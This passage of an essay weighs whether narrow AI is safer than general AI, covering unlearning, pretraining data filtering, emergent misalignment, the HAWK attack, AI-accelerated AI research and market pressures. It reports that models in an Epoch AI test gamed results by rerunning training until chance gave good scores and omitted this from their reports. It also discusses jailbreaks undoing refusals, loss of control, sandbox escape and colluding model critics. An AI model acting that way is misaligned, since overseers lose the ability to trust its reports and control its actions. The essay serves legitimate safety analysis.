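Robotics provides some evidence against specialists, even though a robot's data are camera images and movements, which might be expected to favor them. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), one of the few controlled studies in the field, compared control programs first trained on many handling tasks with programs trained on a single task. The trials used both real robots and simulations, and were blind and in random order. The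 broadly trained programs were more successful and more robust, and they could learn complicated new tasks from a fraction of the data.

*RoboChallenge* (2025) found a weaker advantage for specialists on 30 tasks with real robots. Versions of a robot model tuned for each task did best overall, but a single version covering many tasks beat them on some tasks. No version was very good, and the average success rate across all the models tested was 22%.

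Robot data are scarce because somebody has to operate a robot to collect them, and training on related tasks usually helps most when data are scarce. Toyota's broad training consisted entirely of robot tasks, so it shows that learning to stack cups helps a robot learn to fold shirts, but not whether training on text such as novels would also help. A safety policy could confine a system to robotics without losing this advantage, but would lose it by confining the system to a single job.

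### Specialists as tools

General models now use many specialist models as tools. Varambally and colleagues built Zephyrus, an agent in which a language model answers questions about the weather by writing short programs. The programs can look up past weather, find places on a map, run a climate simulation or call Stormer, a specialist forecasting network. On a test of 2,230 questions, GPT-5-Mini got 17% right without the tools and 61% with them.

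Much of that gain came from having the data, because many of the questions only required looking something up. On the hardest questions, such as detecting extreme events or writing a professional forecast report, the general-model agents got only 14% to 38% right, even with a good forecasting tool.

In other fields, combining a language model with specialist methods already works well. Rezaee describes MLE-STAR, in which a language model finds existing prediction methods, tests which parts matter and refines them. It won medals in 64% of the data-science competitions its developers tested it on. Rezaee calls this orchestration rather than replacement, because the specialist methods still make the predictions.

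Keeping a specialist as a tool inside a general system does not keep AI narrow by Aguirre's standard, which allows powerful systems made of many parts only if no single part comes close to AGI. In Zephyrus, the part in charge is a leading general model. The forecasting network it uses is still narrow, since it has no goals, can't write a sentence and can only predict the weather. But the system that users deal with is general, and the network makes it more capable.

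Keeping the ability to predict protein folding in a separate tool lets the operator control access to it. The general models that Liu and colleagues tested could hardly predict how a protein folds without tools, so an operator who withholds the folding program also withholds the ability. This is a firmer limit than an instruction not to discuss proteins, because a clever request can't bring out a skill the model doesn't have. But it works only while the tool is hard to obtain. Anyone can download ESMFold, and an agent with internet access and a suitable computer could install it.

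## Can a general model be made narrow, and does it stay narrow?

Outside fields like weather forecasting and protein folding, the strongest specialists are mostly general models with extra training. Anyone who wants a narrow system for medicine therefore has to start with a model that also contains knowledge of computer security, chemistry and persuasion, and then remove what medicine doesn't require.

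Developers can try to make a general model narrow in four ways. Pruning cuts parts out of the network. Distillation trains a new network on the old one's outputs in a single subject. Unlearning trains the model to lose an ability, and data filtering leaves material out of pretraining so the model never acquires it. Most companies do none of these, because restricting the product is much easier.

### A restricted product still contains the whole model

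*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) points out that AI agents typically use carefully written prompts to confine a general model. A prompt only adds text to the model's input, and a filter is a separate program that checks the input or output. Neither changes the model's weights, so, as the Chevrolet dealer's customers discovered, the model keeps every ability it had.

Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights but usually doesn't remove the underlying abilities, so people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a model gains its abilities more or less indiscriminately in pretraining, and that post-training mostly makes them usable. Restricting a product through refusal training may be good enough while the company keeps the weights on its own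 servers and monitors how people use the model, but it offers very little protection once somebody else has the weights.

### Pruning makes a model smaller, but perhaps not narrower

Michaud and colleagues, whose parity experiment showed that a network may need broad training to learn a narrow skill, also tried to extract one skill from a general model afterwards. They chose the skill of predicting Python code, and pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model from Meta, in three steps:

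1. They estimated how much each component of the network, such as a neuron, mattered for Python.
2. They deleted the components that mattered least.
3. They trained the remaining network on more Python, to repair the damage.

Switching off every component in turn to see what happens would take too long in a language model, so they used an estimate:

$$\hat{s} = \left|\sum_{i} \theta_i \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

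Here the *θ<sub>i</sub>* are the component's weights and *L* is the model's error on Python. The derivative is the rate at which the error changes as a weight changes. If a component had a single weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 0.02, deleting the component should change the error by about 0.01.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation. For distillation, they trained a new network, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that a larger Llama model, the teacher, assigned to every possible next fragment of a Python file. These probabilities contain more information than the one fragment that came next. The researchers also trained networks on Python from scratch, without a teacher.

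For a network of a given size, pruning needed much less Python training data than either alternative to reach the same error. Michaud and colleagues call this finding tentative because they didn't tune the settings for each size. The pruned network also had an enormous head start from Llama's pretraining. That makes the comparison unfair as a test of methods, but a developer would have the same head start, since anyone can download Llama.

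The most interesting result is that, after a moderate amount of retraining, networks that had lost random components predicted Python about as well as those that had lost the components least relevant to Python. Each of the model's skills apparently uses many components and shares them with other skills, so there is no separate set of "Python neurons".

Unwanted skills may survive pruning just as well as the wanted one. Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned models only on Python, so their experiment doesn't show whether the models became narrow. They did look for unwanted skills in much smaller networks that had learned two unrelated parity tasks. When they pruned such a network as far as they could while keeping one task, they could often recover part of the other with a little more training. How much they could recover depended on the random numbers the network started from.

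In the small networks, an extra training step before pruning solved this problem. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task, with a penalty for every group of weights that wasn't close to zero. This concentrated the wanted skill in fewer neurons, and the researchers could no longer recover the other task, however much or little they pruned. In the language model, the same penalty made Python prediction slightly worse, and pruning and retraining without it was more efficient. A developer who only wants a good, cheap Python model would therefore skip the step most likely to make it narrow.

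Training a student from random weights on Python alone was one of the methods that performed worse, even though such a student should be narrower than a pruned Llama because it inherits nothing directly. Michaud and colleagues suspect that whether a strong narrow model can be made depends on what a general model's intelligence consists of. If it is a large collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to copy out the ones they want. If it is closer to a single method applied to everything, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

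### Unlearning can hide an ability without removing it

Unlearning starts with two sets of examples, one showing the ability to remove and one showing what to keep. A simple version trains the model to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{keep}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

so that its error rises on the first set and stays low on the second. The model soon does badly in tests of the unwanted ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated whether the ability had really gone.

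They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model, on both Korean and English text, until the two gave almost identical outputs. Judged by outputs alone, unlearning could not look better than this. But when the researchers then trained both models on some Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the other, which showed that its weights still contained knowledge of Korean that its outputs had not revealed.

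Tests of what a system does therefore aren't enough to show that it is narrow. Two models can give the same answers to every question an inspector thinks of, even though one needs only a short course of training to gain abilities that the other lacks.

Lee and colleagues also found a remedy. When a new network with random weights learned to imitate the unlearned model, it copied the behaviour and left most of the hidden ability behind. Starting again from random weights is expensive, so they tried damaging the unlearned model instead:

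$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where *N* is random noise and *β* sets its strength. With *α* at 0, nothing changes. As *α* rises, less of the old network survives, so the ability becomes harder to recover and the repair takes longer. At the strongest setting, the result was about as durable as training a new model on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computing.

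Those tests used small models and covered languages and arithmetic. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from one of Google's Gemma models, the removal was more durable than with ordinary unlearning, but the model's score on a broad exam fell by almost five points. They attribute the drop to the short repair stage, which used a tiny fraction of the amount of text Google used for pretraining. A large developer could run a longer repair stage.

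### Leaving hazardous material out of pretraining

The best-known attempt to stop a model from learning something in the first place is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team wanted a model that knew ordinary science but lacked knowledge that might help somebody make a biological weapon. They filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It passed any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
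2. A small neural network, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, read the rest and rejected those that seemed hazardous.

The strictest filter skipped the second stage and dropped every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final part. Even the two-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

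The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights and tested them on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The standard test was poor, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when guessing should score 25%. On a stricter version, in which the model couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. They were not noticeably worse at common sense, reading or general knowledge outside biology.

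Further training can restore what filtering removes, but the gap held up against more than ten times as much hostile training as earlier safeguards had survived. Harmless training on unrelated text didn't close it at all. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of training they tested isn't large in absolute terms. They think the difficulty of collecting good hazardous data would hold people back more than the cost of computing.

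A filtered model still answered well when the team gave it a research summary containing the answer. The team point out that anyone who can supply such a summary may not need the model much. But the result is a problem for narrow AI in general, because a model that reads well and has a search tool can work in a subject it wasn't trained on. Removing the subject's facts therefore removes only part of the ability.

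In other experiments, the gap was less durable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that people could reverse the filtering of protein models with relatively few resources. *DETER* (2026) added training against the unwanted subject, which made the removal last considerably longer than filtering alone, but it still took little training to undo. How long a gap lasts seems to vary a great deal with the model and the subject, and filtering is better thought of as a delay than as a permanent removal.

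### Cutting closer to the boundary

Filtering whole documents is crude, because a page about farming may contain one sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, or word fragments. They tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, as a harmless stand-in for removing something dangerous. A classifier used context to mark the medical tokens, since a "virus" may infect a person or a computer. They then either left those tokens in the training text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a blank marker.

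With blank markers, Rathi and Radford's largest model, which has 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents reduced the equivalent computing power only to about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. The effect grew with model size, but Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

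These models' answers to health questions resembled those of the expert systems that failed at the edge of their domain. One answer was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. But the models could still identify medical questions, and with some training they learned to refuse them while answering other questions normally. This suggests that a narrow system can recognise topics outside its field with little knowledge of them.

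A different approach lets the model learn the hazardous subject but keeps it in a separate part of the network. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved some of a model's weights for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those weights, which the researchers set to zero after training. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this did less damage to knowledge of other subjects than filtering did, for the same loss of biology. The method made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

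*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its network has a large core and a small module each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When the model trains on virology, it uses both the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the core only half the time, so most virology-specific knowledge ends up in the module. An operator can later switch off any of the four modules, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations, whereas filtering would need a new run for each.

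Separate modules also cope better than filtering with incomplete labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, a filtered model still learned the subjects it was meant to lack as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training, compared with 60% for the modular network. Once labelled virology has shaped a module, that module seems to absorb unlabelled virology too.

Much of the skill of predicting a virology paper is the skill of predicting English, which comes from the core, so the figure is still 60% even though the subject is supposed to be missing. The gap widened with model size, up to 5 billion weights, because a larger model learns more that is specific to each subject. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives post-training, and Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily. *Open Technical Problems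 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of attacking and defending computers, which rely on much the same knowledge. It also leaves open whether a model could work out a dangerous ability from harmless text that every filter would pass.

### Removing one subject is easier than keeping only one

Each of these filtering experiments made a general model slightly less general. *Deep Ignorance* kept more than 90% of its training documents, and the resulting model could still discuss law, cooking and football. To build a narrow medical system, developers would have to keep the medical documents and remove nearly everything else.

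This is harder because medicine depends on skills from other subjects, which the developer would have to keep. Rathi and Radford's results hint at the harm from removing too much. They tried removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and the more they removed, the worse the models became at everything, including the subjects they were trying to protect. Training a model on one subject alone, as in Hubinger's STEM AI, would mean removing far more than half of the tokens.

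Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, tried to remove everything except medical knowledge from small general models, including versions of Llama. Since nobody can list everything a model has learned, they had each model write varied text and treated that as a sample of what it had learned. They trained the model to give every possible next fragment of such text the same probability, while also training it on medical questions and answers. Whenever the finished model's predictions were close to uniform, software replaced its output with a fixed refusal.

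These are the results, in per cent, for the largest model, OLMo-2-7B:

| Test | Before | After | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions (average of four tests) | 50.6 | 47.5 | varies |
| Easy school science | 76.3 | 47.9 | 25 |
| Everyday physical sense | 77.3 | 64.2 | 50 |
| Choosing a sensible ending to a passage | 59.6 | 35.4 | 25 |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 44.2 | 23.1 | 25 |
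| Arithmetic word problems | 71.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

The model kept most of its medical skill and lost much of its skill in other areas, so a general model can become much narrower. It also answered almost no harmful questions, even with prompts designed to get around its safeguards. Such prompts often work by disguising a harmful request as an ordinary one, which doesn't help when the model can no longer handle ordinary requests either.

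But the abilities the model kept don't match the ones medicine needs very closely. It still did much better than chance at school science, partly because questions about health and biology resemble medical ones. It also lost almost all its arithmetic, which a hospital would need if it used the model to help with drug doses. This loss hardly affected its scores on the medical tests, so a developer who relied on them might not notice it.

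The narrowing also didn't last. A small amount of ordinary further training brought back much of the harmful behaviour. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that their method suppresses abilities without fully erasing them, and they recommend it only for models that nobody will train again. Copying the result into a fresh network, as Lee and colleagues did, might make it last longer, but Sasaki's team don't report trying this. They also needed to start from a general model, because a network with random weights trained on the same medical material never learned to write properly and scored almost zero.

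### Narrow training can change behaviour everywhere

Training a model on one subject can also change what it does in others. When Sasaki and colleagues gave their models the medical training without the forgetting, the models generally got better at medicine, but all four more often answered harmful questions unrelated to medicine. On one set of such questions, OLMo-2-7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.9% to 13.4%. The medical material was harmless, so the new training most likely weakened the model's earlier training to refuse.

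Training a model to misbehave in one small area can make it misbehave in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) counts only changes in behaviour on subjects outside the training, and excludes models that have merely become less competent. The paper tested eight open models with thirteen training datasets that can cause the effect. Two models with the same overall rate of bad answers can be misaligned in entirely different ways, so a single score isn't enough to show what the training did.

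Researchers are still working out how robust the effect is. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, and that the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions would bring it out. The training also shifted this activity in similar directions for the narrow task and for unrelated questions. That fits Michaud and colleagues' finding that skills share components, since changing a shared component for one purpose changes it for all the others.

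*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Controlling for answer length also removed most of the rapid recovery that earlier work had reported after a little good training. These results are a reason to distrust precise figures for the effect, but not to dismiss it.

An adapted model should be tested outside its field as well as within it, because it can still answer questions on other subjects and the tuning may have changed those answers. A company that tunes a general model to give legal advice, for example, should also check how it answers questions about medicine, money and violence.

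## Would a superhuman system confined to one domain be safe?

Suppose a company overcomes these difficulties and builds a system that is superhuman in one field, incompetent in every other, and impossible to retrain. People could still misuse it to cause harm deliberately. It could cause accidents by giving wrong answers that somebody acts on. Its operators could also lose control of it if it pursued something they didn't want and they couldn't stop it.

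Domain restriction helps most in preventing loss of control. A system can work against its operators only if it has some information about them or the computers it runs on, and a weather model has no such information. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that loss of control depends on AGI, while many other serious risks don't. But loss of control seems possible without AGI. A system whose only domain was software would still have information about how people secure computers, and the sandbox around it would itself be software.

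Confining a system to one domain can make some accidents less likely and others more likely. Developers can test a narrow system on a representative sample of its inputs, which should catch many errors. But the system may make other errors because it lacks knowledge from outside its domain. For example, the medical model that Sasaki and colleagues narrowed lost its ability to do arithmetic. Errors are also harder to catch when the system is superhuman, because people can't easily check work that is better than their own.

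Restricting a system to one domain prevents misuse only outside that domain. A chess engine can help someone do nothing worse than cheat at chess, but a system specialized in another field could help someone do much more harm. Because AI progress is uneven, Transformer expects the first large-scale harms to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

### Biological design models

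Biological design models learn from protein sequences, molecular structures or genomes, and propose new molecules with a desired property. Researchers use them to look for medicines, vaccines and enzymes. Many are domain-trained systems with no language or goals, so loss of control is hardly a concern. But Transformer calls biology the "obvious example" of dangerous narrow AI, because a malicious expert wouldn't need AGI to develop a new biological weapon, only a model with powerful biological abilities.

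Misusing a design model takes expertise, because turning a design into anything real requires a laboratory, materials and practical skill that the model doesn't supply. A general chatbot could help with more of the steps and assist people with less training. Keeping a design model narrow therefore probably limits how many people could misuse it, but not how much damage a skilled team could do with it.

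Narrowness also removes one possible safeguard. A general model can refuse a request because of its apparent purpose, although people find ways around refusals. A protein model receives only a string of letters, with no information about who sent it or why. Its developers therefore need other safeguards, such as checking who gets access or leaving hazardous data out of training. Leaving data out seems to offer weak protection for any model that people can download, because researchers have reversed such filtering in protein models with relatively few resources. Companies that make DNA to order can also screen orders, which helps regardless of the software the customer used.

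A policy that approved AI systems simply because they were narrow would require none of these safeguards.

### What the attack on HAWK shows

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or software update comes from the person or company named on it. HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand future quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US government standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's general model, Claude Mythos Preview, had taken about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a much faster attack on HAWK.

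HAWK relies on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but they hadn't settled whether this could be done. Mythos found such a symmetry, which cut the expected work of recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their intended strength, and short keys were part of HAWK's appeal. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

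Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack harmed no one. An equally good attack on a widely used signature scheme could let whoever had it forge software updates or impersonate a bank. Finding one wouldn't require persuading anyone or breaking into a building, because designers publish their schemes for experts to examine. It might not require much human expertise either. The researcher who worked with Mythos knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas.

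Mythos is a general system, and it used some of its broader abilities to read the research literature and write its own test programs. A system trained only on cryptography might not have found the symmetry. But if such a system did find one, the result would be just as dangerous, and the consequences would depend on who had it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, before it told the public, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency would have had good reason to keep the result secret.

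Mythos also improved the best attack of its type on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That attack is far too slow to run, so people had to check the reasoning. Mythos found the attack in a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because researchers could run it to see whether it recovered a key. If people start to rely on narrow AI systems to design ciphers, a subtle mistake could go unnoticed for years, since no quick test shows that a cipher is secure.

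### Programming does not contain its own effects

A system confined to programming produces software that runs in hospitals, banks, weapons and AI laboratories, whereas a Go program's moves matter only to people playing Go. The programming system could also help people build a general model with abilities it lacks itself. For example, it doesn't need to know much about medicine to help build a medical AI, because a language model learns medicine from its training text, not from the code that trains it.

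Drexler anticipated this in 2019, and called automated research the most direct path to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. He argued that such an explosion wouldn't require a general agent, because AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code and running experiments, and specialised tools could do each of them. Any technique that would let an agent improve itself would speed up ordinary developers' research and development first. The improvement would then come from a whole industry's research rather than from a single program rewriting itself.

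Drexler thought people could supervise this research without slowing it down, because they could set the goals and monitor the work from outside the main loop instead of taking part in every step. He also distinguished basic research from applications that act in the world, which raise different concerns. He argued that a self-improving agent is unnecessary, but that doesn't settle what people will build with the research. They could build AGI, which he expected good services to make easier.

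### How much AI research can AI do?

The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, with access to internal data and about 15 staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

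These figures are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

If the doubling is real, the help that each researcher gets must be much larger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates it with a simple model. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace means finding better algorithms perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter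 equally,

$$\text{speed of research} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing}}$$

With the same computing power, doubling the speed of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate for tripling to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. The calculation depends heavily on giving labour and computing power equal weight. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take less than five times the labour.

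In other tests, AI still fell well short of human researchers. The research group Epoch AI gave two general models 3,000 hours of processor time each and asked them to invent a new post-training method. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for speed, and Claude Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Two newer models also failed to match the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper on it in training.

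Both of the original models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reports hardly mentioned this or left it out. Their transcripts show they recognised the effect on their scores. This sort of deception is a problem for the safety proposal because it requires no knowledge of politics or human psychology, so a model confined to machine learning could do it too.

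Models are weakest where success is hard to check. METR asked some models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer, at what METR calls "borderline above the bar". AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their research wasn't as good as the papers' authors wanted.

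Benchmarks also overstate how well AI performs at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80% reliability, where a task's length is the time it would take a person. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times the length OpenAI had measured on its own internal work, and 41 times the length Google had measured on its own.

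People at Anthropic choose what to work on, but AI does much of the rest, so a large acceleration is still possible. This supports Drexler's claim that AI research can speed up without an agent that runs the whole process. His expectation that specialised tools would do the work has held up less well, because the companies mostly use general models. But those models contribute most to work that a computer can check, which includes much of programming. A system confined to programming could probably supply a good part of that acceleration, although nobody has tried this with a truly narrow system.

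Experts disagree about how soon that becomes dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, though Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

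### Joining narrow systems together

Several narrow systems can also be combined into a broader one. For example, one service might write persuasive letters, another might trade shares and a third might write software. None of them could run a company, but a person who passed work between them could get much further than with any one alone. A program could pass the work along faster, and the third service could write that program.

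Drexler argues that such combinations are manageable. A group of systems with separate, limited tasks doesn't automatically behave like one agent with a single goal, any more than the firms in a supply chain do. He also considers collusion fragile, because operators can disrupt it by using critics with different training and information. With such critics, a group could be more trustworthy than any of its members.

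This depends on the members being different. Suppose a critic misses a harmful plan one time in ten. Three critics whose errors are independent would all miss it only one time in a thousand. Three copies of the same general model would tend to miss the same plans, so the rate would be much closer to one in ten. Companies have strong reasons to use copies, since one good model is cheaper to build and maintain than three.

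The HAWK attack came from a group of this kind. One copy of Mythos had dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. After exchanging messages, they correctly agreed that the attack was effective. But if a safety check consists of one copy reviewing another, a similar exchange could lead the reviewer to drop a sound objection.

Ngo is also still right that testing services separately reveals little about how they will behave together, and Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" needed further study. His safeguards seem most convincing when a person or a simple, fixed program connects the services. When a general model plans the work and assigns the tasks, the narrowness of the other parts is little help in predicting what the whole system will do.

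### Which restrictions reduce risk

One way to sort domains is by what a stranger could do with the system's best output. A restriction to Go or weather forecasting is strong evidence of safety, because the output has few harmful uses and the system has no way to extend its reach.

| Domain | Loss of control | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Very unlikely | Cheating |
| Weather forecasting | Very unlikely | Wrong forecasts that people rely on |
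| Medical diagnosis | Unlikely if doctors decide | The same error in many patients |
| Biological design | Unlikely | Misuse by experts |
| Cryptanalysis | Unlikely | Misuse by whoever has the system |
| Programming and AI research | Possible | Attacks on software, and new general systems |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume that the system works alone. Medicine is also hard to place because a diagnostic system may have to talk to patients. Conversation, like programming, can have effects in any field, because people act on what a system has persuaded them of. Transformer mentions the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which may have played a significant part in several suicides. A system built only for companionship could do that kind of harm without any skill in science or software.

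## Does competition push narrow systems towards generality?

The developer of a narrow system also has to find buyers, who can usually choose a general model instead. Training a large model is very expensive, but selling it to another kind of customer afterwards costs little. If a general model costs $1 billion to train and people use it in 1,000 fields, customers in each field have to cover an average of only $1 million. A company that trains a separate system for one field has to recover the whole training cost from customers in that field, and many fields are too small for that.

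Work also crosses fields. A customer who wants a refund for a broken heater may write in Portuguese, attach a photograph and mention a consumer law. A general model can handle all three, while a set of specialists needs something to choose between them. General models improve without any work by the user. A company that rents one can often switch to the next version by changing a line in its software, but the owner of an adapted model has to train and test it again.

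Specialists can share the first of these advantages, however. When a developer publishes the weights of a general model, other companies can adapt it without paying for the pretraining. Companies that train a system only on data from its domain don't get this saving. Competition might therefore eliminate such systems while leaving plenty of room for specialised products built on general models.

### Tools, agents and bounded services

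Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition also pushes AI towards autonomy. Here, a tool AI only supplies information, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, Google Maps suggests a route, but a person drives the car. An agent carries out the action itself.

Part of the argument is about speed. If an AI system takes a share *p* of the time needed for a job, making the system *k* times faster speeds up the whole job by

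$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

By Amdahl's law, the time a person spends approving an AI system's work limits how much the system can speed up a job. If approval takes up half the time, a system that is ten times faster makes the job only 1.8 times faster, and even an infinitely fast one just doubles the speed. A competitor that removes the person has no such limit. People can also make the results worse. In a form of chess where each player can consult an engine, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007, in Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

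Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up. An agent can always refrain from acting, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The argument compares the best possible systems, so an agent built on a limited budget might still do worse than a good tool.

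None of this requires the agent to be general. One of Gwern's examples is a high-frequency trading program, which buys and sells without waiting for approval but can't do anything else. Competition could therefore turn narrow tools into narrow agents, such as Waymo's cars. The pressure towards generality comes from jobs that require many different skills. An agent that runs an advertising campaign, for example, has to write, analyse sales figures, negotiate prices and understand what might offend people.

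Drexler replies that buyers want particular jobs done, and the market for customer service partly supports him. The software company Intercom, now called Fin, sells a very narrow service, charging 99 cents for each customer's problem that its AI resolves. But the AI works without a person approving each answer, as Gwern would expect.

### A specialist in customer service

Fin relied on general models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write its answers until spring 2026, when it replaced them with its own model, Fin Apex 1.0. According to VentureBeat, the company found that Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' problems without human help. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resolved 69.6%. Apex also answered 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model and cost about a fifth as much to run as the leading general models.

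Two percentage points is a modest lead. Fin handles over two million conversations a week, so a lead of that size would mean about 40,000 more resolved each week, worth roughly $2 million a year at 99 cents each. Fin's AI team has about 60 people, whose total pay is probably several times that. The lower running cost probably matters more, though the company hasn't published how much it saves in total.

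The company's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, reports a more striking result in Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75% when Apex replaced Sonnet 4.0. But Sonnet 4.0 was already several versions old, so switching to a newer general model would probably have produced some of that improvement.

McCabe argues that general models are now more intelligent than customer service requires. A cheaper model can therefore win the work if it has good judgement and a pleasant manner, which a company can teach it from records of real conversations. Fin has billions of such records, which the AI laboratories lack. He compares this to business disruption, in which a cheap product that is good enough takes customers from an expensive one that is better than they need. The investor Tunguz doubts that the advantage will last, because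 general models have tended to catch up with specialised ones.

Fin has kept its lead so far by continuing to retrain. It replaced Apex 1.0 with Apex 2.0, which uses a stronger base model and new training data, and reports 8.6% more confirmed resolutions with the new version. Its separate model for complicated, multi-step cases achieved 15% more confirmed resolutions than Anthropic's newer Sonnet 5. Fin calls Sonnet 5 the best of the leading general models it tested for this work, but it doesn't name the others, and Sonnet 5 is one of Anthropic's cheaper models. All these figures are the company's own. They suggest that an adapted model can stay ahead for longer than Harvey's legal system did, if its owner keeps paying for new versions.

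Apex also depends on general models for its starting point. Fin built it from a general model with published weights, which the company refuses to name, and plans to change the base model over time. McCabe calls pretraining "kind of a commodity now", but that is true for Fin only as long as someone else pretrains models and gives away the weights.

Some of Fin's other models are much narrower. One identifies which of 45 languages a customer is using, another ranks search results, and another decides when to hand a conversation to a person. The product uses nine models in total, an arrangement close to Drexler's network of services. A company has little reason to pay for a model with broader abilities to do small, repetitive jobs like these.

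But the product as a whole is becoming broader. Fin plans to move from customer service into sales and marketing, and McCabe imagines a shoe shop's assistant that gives style advice and answers questions about deliveries. In June Salesforce (2026) agreed to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion. It praised Apex as a model built for customer support, but it wants to offer AI agents across all of a company's work. Even if Apex remains a specialist, customers may encounter it as one part of a much more general system.

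### A specialist in programming

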